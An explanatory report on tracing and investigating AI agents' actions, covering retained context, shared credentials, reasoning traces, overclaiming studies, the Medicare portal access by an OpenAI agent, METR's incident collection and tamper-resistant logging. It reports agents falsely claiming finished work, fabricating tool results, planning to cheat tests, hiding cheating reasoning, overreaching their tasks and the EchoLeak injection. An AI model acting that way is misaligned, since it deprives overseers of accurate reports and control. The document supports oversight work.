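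Shoppers can see that Amazon blocked Muse, but they can't reverse the decision, and Amazon gains if they use its own assistant instead. Amazon's security concerns may still be sound. It could address them by admitting outside agents that identify themselves and don't store passwords, but it would then also have to accept orders from shoppers who never see its advertisements.

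## Why an agent's actions can be hard to see and trace

Nobody can decide who should answer for a harmful payment until someone finds out how it happened. The finance manager may be unable to do that even if she has full authority to inspect the office agent's work. She may not know what the model read before it acted, which actions were the agent's, why the model chose them, or whether the agent finished the job it reported as done. These gaps have different causes, so a record that provides one kind of information may not provide the others.

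### What the agent saw

The harness may discard the context it assembled for a step as soon as the model answers. The manager can't rely on the conversation on screen to reconstruct that context, because compaction may have removed parts of the conversation from the model's input.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need the model's complete inputs, including any outside text. Its main case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it, but the public information doesn't establish whether the model failed to tell the email's hidden commands from the user's or told them apart and complied anyway, and those explanations call for different repairs.

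A vendor that keeps the inputs may delete them before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the vendors stored nothing by default. A customer can keep its own copy, but it can't read the encrypted part of a session that Codex has compacted.

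### What the agent did, and under whose name

The office agent voided ledger entries under the manager's login, and many engineers' agents work the same way. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. In the same survey, 40% of organisations, and 46% of those in finance, had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. The figures don't establish that shared logins caused those failures. The 40% may also include organisations that failed only once and traced many other actions successfully.

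When an agent shares a person's login, the record doesn't reliably show who acted. The manager may be blamed for something the agent did, and an employee who dishonestly voids an entry can blame the agent. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 79% of 600 security chiefs surveyed by Trellix, a security company, said AI makes incidents involving insiders slower and more complicated to investigate.

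Outsiders have even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information available at the end of 2025. Only seven had stable, published details that a website could use to recognise them. Six sent traffic that appeared to come from an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so it looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't identify the user or instruction behind it.

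### Why it did it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be useful evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But the model generates this text just as it generates its answer, and the text can leave out what determined the action. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such omissions.

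Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. A vendor that trains its model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may therefore destroy some of the evidence an investigator would want. Users also often see only part of the reasoning. Of the 30 agents in the Index, ten provided visible reasoning and detailed traces of their actions, while six provided summarised reasoning without detailed traces.

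Training decisions that leave no trace in the session may also cause an agent's action. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify. It suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial might together have caused the flattery.

### Whether it succeeded

An agent usually ends a task with a report, and many users read nothing else. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are true. They asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. They compared each final report with the recorded tool calls. All the files fitted within each model's input limit. A file counted as covered if the agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file.

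The agents left at least one file uncovered in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Their reports on those 774 runs were mostly misleading.

| What the report did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that made the false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

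This measure counts a file as uncovered if a search finds nothing in it, so some reviews counted as incomplete may have been sensible searches. Even then, an agent shouldn't claim to have read a file it only searched. A language model sorted the reports into the three groups, which adds some error. The five tasks were all file reviews, so they can't represent all the work that agents do.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found the same kind of error in simulated customer service. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success. These made up 6% of all 9,876 runs. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, had the highest rate, at 79% of its failures. In its reasoning, the model tended to justify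 the claim rather than check it.

False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may explain the difference, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

Asking another language model to read the record didn't help much. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges took confident closing language as a sign of success. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. For the invoice task, however, checking the ledger directly is the most reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded.

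Some false reports begin when a tool fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that agents stated a value the tool had never returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The paper attributes most of this to tools that failed without signalling an error. Adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure state the agent could report, cut the rate roughly tenfold. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), false claims of success after a visible tool failure fell from 22.8% to 0.8% when the instructions required evidence for any claim of success. The fixes take little work, and tool authors could start by returning a clear error when a tool fails.

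### One wrong payment

Suppose the company later lets the office agent pay invoices below $5,000. In May, an accountant discovers that the agent paid $4,200 in March on an invoice the supplier had already replaced. The table adapts the list of records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping.

| Record | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| The manager's request and standing instructions | Had she authorised payments of this kind? |
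| The context just before the payment | Did the model have the supplier's email about the replacement? |
| The harness's log of searches, compaction and sub-agents | If the email was missing, which component left it out? |
| The tool call with its exact values | Did the agent request $4,200, or did the connector change the amount? |
| The tool's reply, and the ledger before and after | Was the invoice already marked as replaced? |
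| The identity behind the call | Did the office agent pay, or somebody else with the manager's login? |
| The approval prompt and the answer to it | Did anyone allow the payment, and what could they see? |
| The model's written reasoning | What grounds did the model give at the time? |
| The versions of the model, harness and connector | Had an update just changed something, and can anyone repeat the run? |
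| The bank's confirmation | Did the money leave the account? |

The accountant probably has the bank's confirmation and the ledger, which show that the company paid the wrong invoice but not what to change. Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into system factors such as training and the harness's code, contextual factors such as tools and information, and cognitive errors, their term for observable flaws in how an agent handles what it receives. If the supplier's email never reached the model, the company should repair the search or the compaction. If the email was in the context and the model applied it to a different invoice, a better search would not help. The accountant can't tell the two cases apart without the saved context.

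The model's written reasoning might mention the email, but that wouldn't establish that the email made a difference. A better test is to repeat the step with and without the email. An investigator could load the saved context into the same model version, connect it to a dummy payment tool, and run it 20 times each way. If the agent paid in 2 runs with the email and 17 without it (invented figures), the missing email would be a likely cause. The test gives probabilities, so it can't prove what happened in March. It also becomes impossible once the vendor withdraws that model version.

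### The Medicare statistics portal

Australian officials learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal only twelve weeks later, when OpenAI told them. The portal belongs to Services Australia and publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

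Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates from documents that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
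| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* dates the access to 18 June, which fits the time difference with the United States. OpenAI found the access while reviewing earlier runs, after revelations that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

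The first 54 days of delay were mainly due to OpenAI not noticing the access. It had records of the run, and its review later found the access in them, but it was searching through billions of runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell those affected, a delay that better logging would not have shortened. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

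According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. He was commenting on another organisation's monitoring, so this is weak evidence of what Services Australia would eventually have found. Still, although the agency formally controlled its portal throughout, it couldn't act on an intrusion it didn't know about. Even if it had found the intrusion in its own logs, only OpenAI's records could have connected it to an agent's task.

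OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

### METR's 44 incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. By mid-2026, METR had gathered 44 cases. It found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception (the steps the agent took to avoid detection).

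Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. The collection can't show that agents generally leave evidence, because a case in which an agent erased its traces would be unlikely to be included. It also can't show how often such incidents happen, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own evaluations. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe ones.

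METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would help them find causes that session logs don't record, but vendors would have to give outsiders access to their most closely guarded material.

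### What vendors disclose and companies believe they can see

A deployer choosing an agent often can't find out how its vendor tested it. The AI Agent Index has eight fields on safety and evaluation for each of its 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

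An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, so the vendor may have done the tests without publishing them. The researchers didn't test the products themselves, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. The products have also changed since the end of 2025. The Index is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about safety. It also recorded 12 agents that either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

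Companies that use agents tend to believe they can see what those agents do. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, while 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* confirms that Illumio, a security company, ran the study.

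The answers are consistent, because a company can know which systems its agents reach without being able to audit each action. The gap between the answers means that at least 35% of respondents claimed to know which systems their agents reach but did not claim to be able to audit each action. Someone investigating a single wrong payment needs that audit.

The figures in other surveys depend just as much on the question asked. ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps* reports that only 23% of more than 1,600 respondents claimed full visibility into their agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a Cloud Security Alliance study in which 68% of respondents were confident that they could monitor their agents. If the 82% in the title comes from the same respondents, at least half of them were confident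 despite having discovered agents they hadn't known about. Security companies commissioned or conducted all of these surveys and have an interest in alarming results, but it is harder to attribute this contradiction within one group of respondents to that interest than it is any single percentage.

### Separate identities for agents

If the office agent had its own account, the ledger would list the four voided entries under the agent's name, with the manager as the person it was acting for. The company could also withdraw the agent's access without locking her out. Revoking a shared credential can disrupt every service that depends on it. Organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace a compromised credential.

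Giving agents their own accounts means that somebody has to maintain those additional accounts. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and a forgotten agent's account keeps its permissions. Websites can also refuse an agent more easily if it identifies itself, as Amazon refused Muse. Users may therefore prefer an agent that does not identify itself, even though websites then cannot tell its actions from a person's.

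### Keeping the context

Storing the context takes less space than one might expect. Suppose each step of a task adds k tokens and nothing leaves the context. Over n steps, saving the whole context every time takes

k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, while saving only the additions takes k × n. For 60 steps of 2,500 tokens, that is about 4.6 million tokens against 150,000, or roughly 18 megabytes of text against 0.6. The smaller record is enough to rebuild each context only if the harness also logs everything it removed or summarised. Screenshots and scanned documents would take far more space.

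Searching records can cost more than storing them. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. A small company has far less data to review, but no employee assigned to do it.

Privacy is the harder problem. A full record of the invoice task contains suppliers' bank details, colleagues' emails and whatever else the agent opened, and it gives the employer a detailed view of the manager's working day. In Trellix's survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting incidents, at 46%. A store of these records would also be a valuable target for attackers.

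Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer for agents that handle money or other sensitive matters. Incident reports could include redacted versions of the logs. With a 30-day limit, the context for the wrong payment in March would have been deleted before the accountant started looking, so a company should base the period on how long it usually takes to notice an error.

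### Logs that resist tampering

An agent with broad access to a computer may be able to edit the log of its own actions. The harness should therefore write the log and store it where neither the agent nor its login can change it. A standard way to make later changes detectable is to link the entries:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i).

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The new entry is r_i, the fingerprint of the log so far is h_{i−1}, and ‖ joins the two. Altering one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company has to keep a recent fingerprint elsewhere.

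A log that nobody can alter conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. The company can store the supplier's email separately and put only a fingerprint of it in the log. It can then delete the email without altering the log, but an investigator can no longer read what the agent read.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that records permission decisions and tool calls as structured events and keeps replayable traces. One of the threats it lists is that, after a failure, nobody can determine which tool call or decision caused it. The paper offers no formal guarantee of safety, and its description of the design doesn't show how much the harness would help an investigation.

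METR found no agent that had effectively erased its traces, so most companies would probably gain more at present from reading their existing logs and giving agents separate identities than from making the logs tamper-resistant. Tamper resistance also doesn't correct an entry that was wrong from the start. If the connector records an invoice approval as "marked as checked", a protected log will preserve those words, and the accountant will still have to find the payment in the bank statement.
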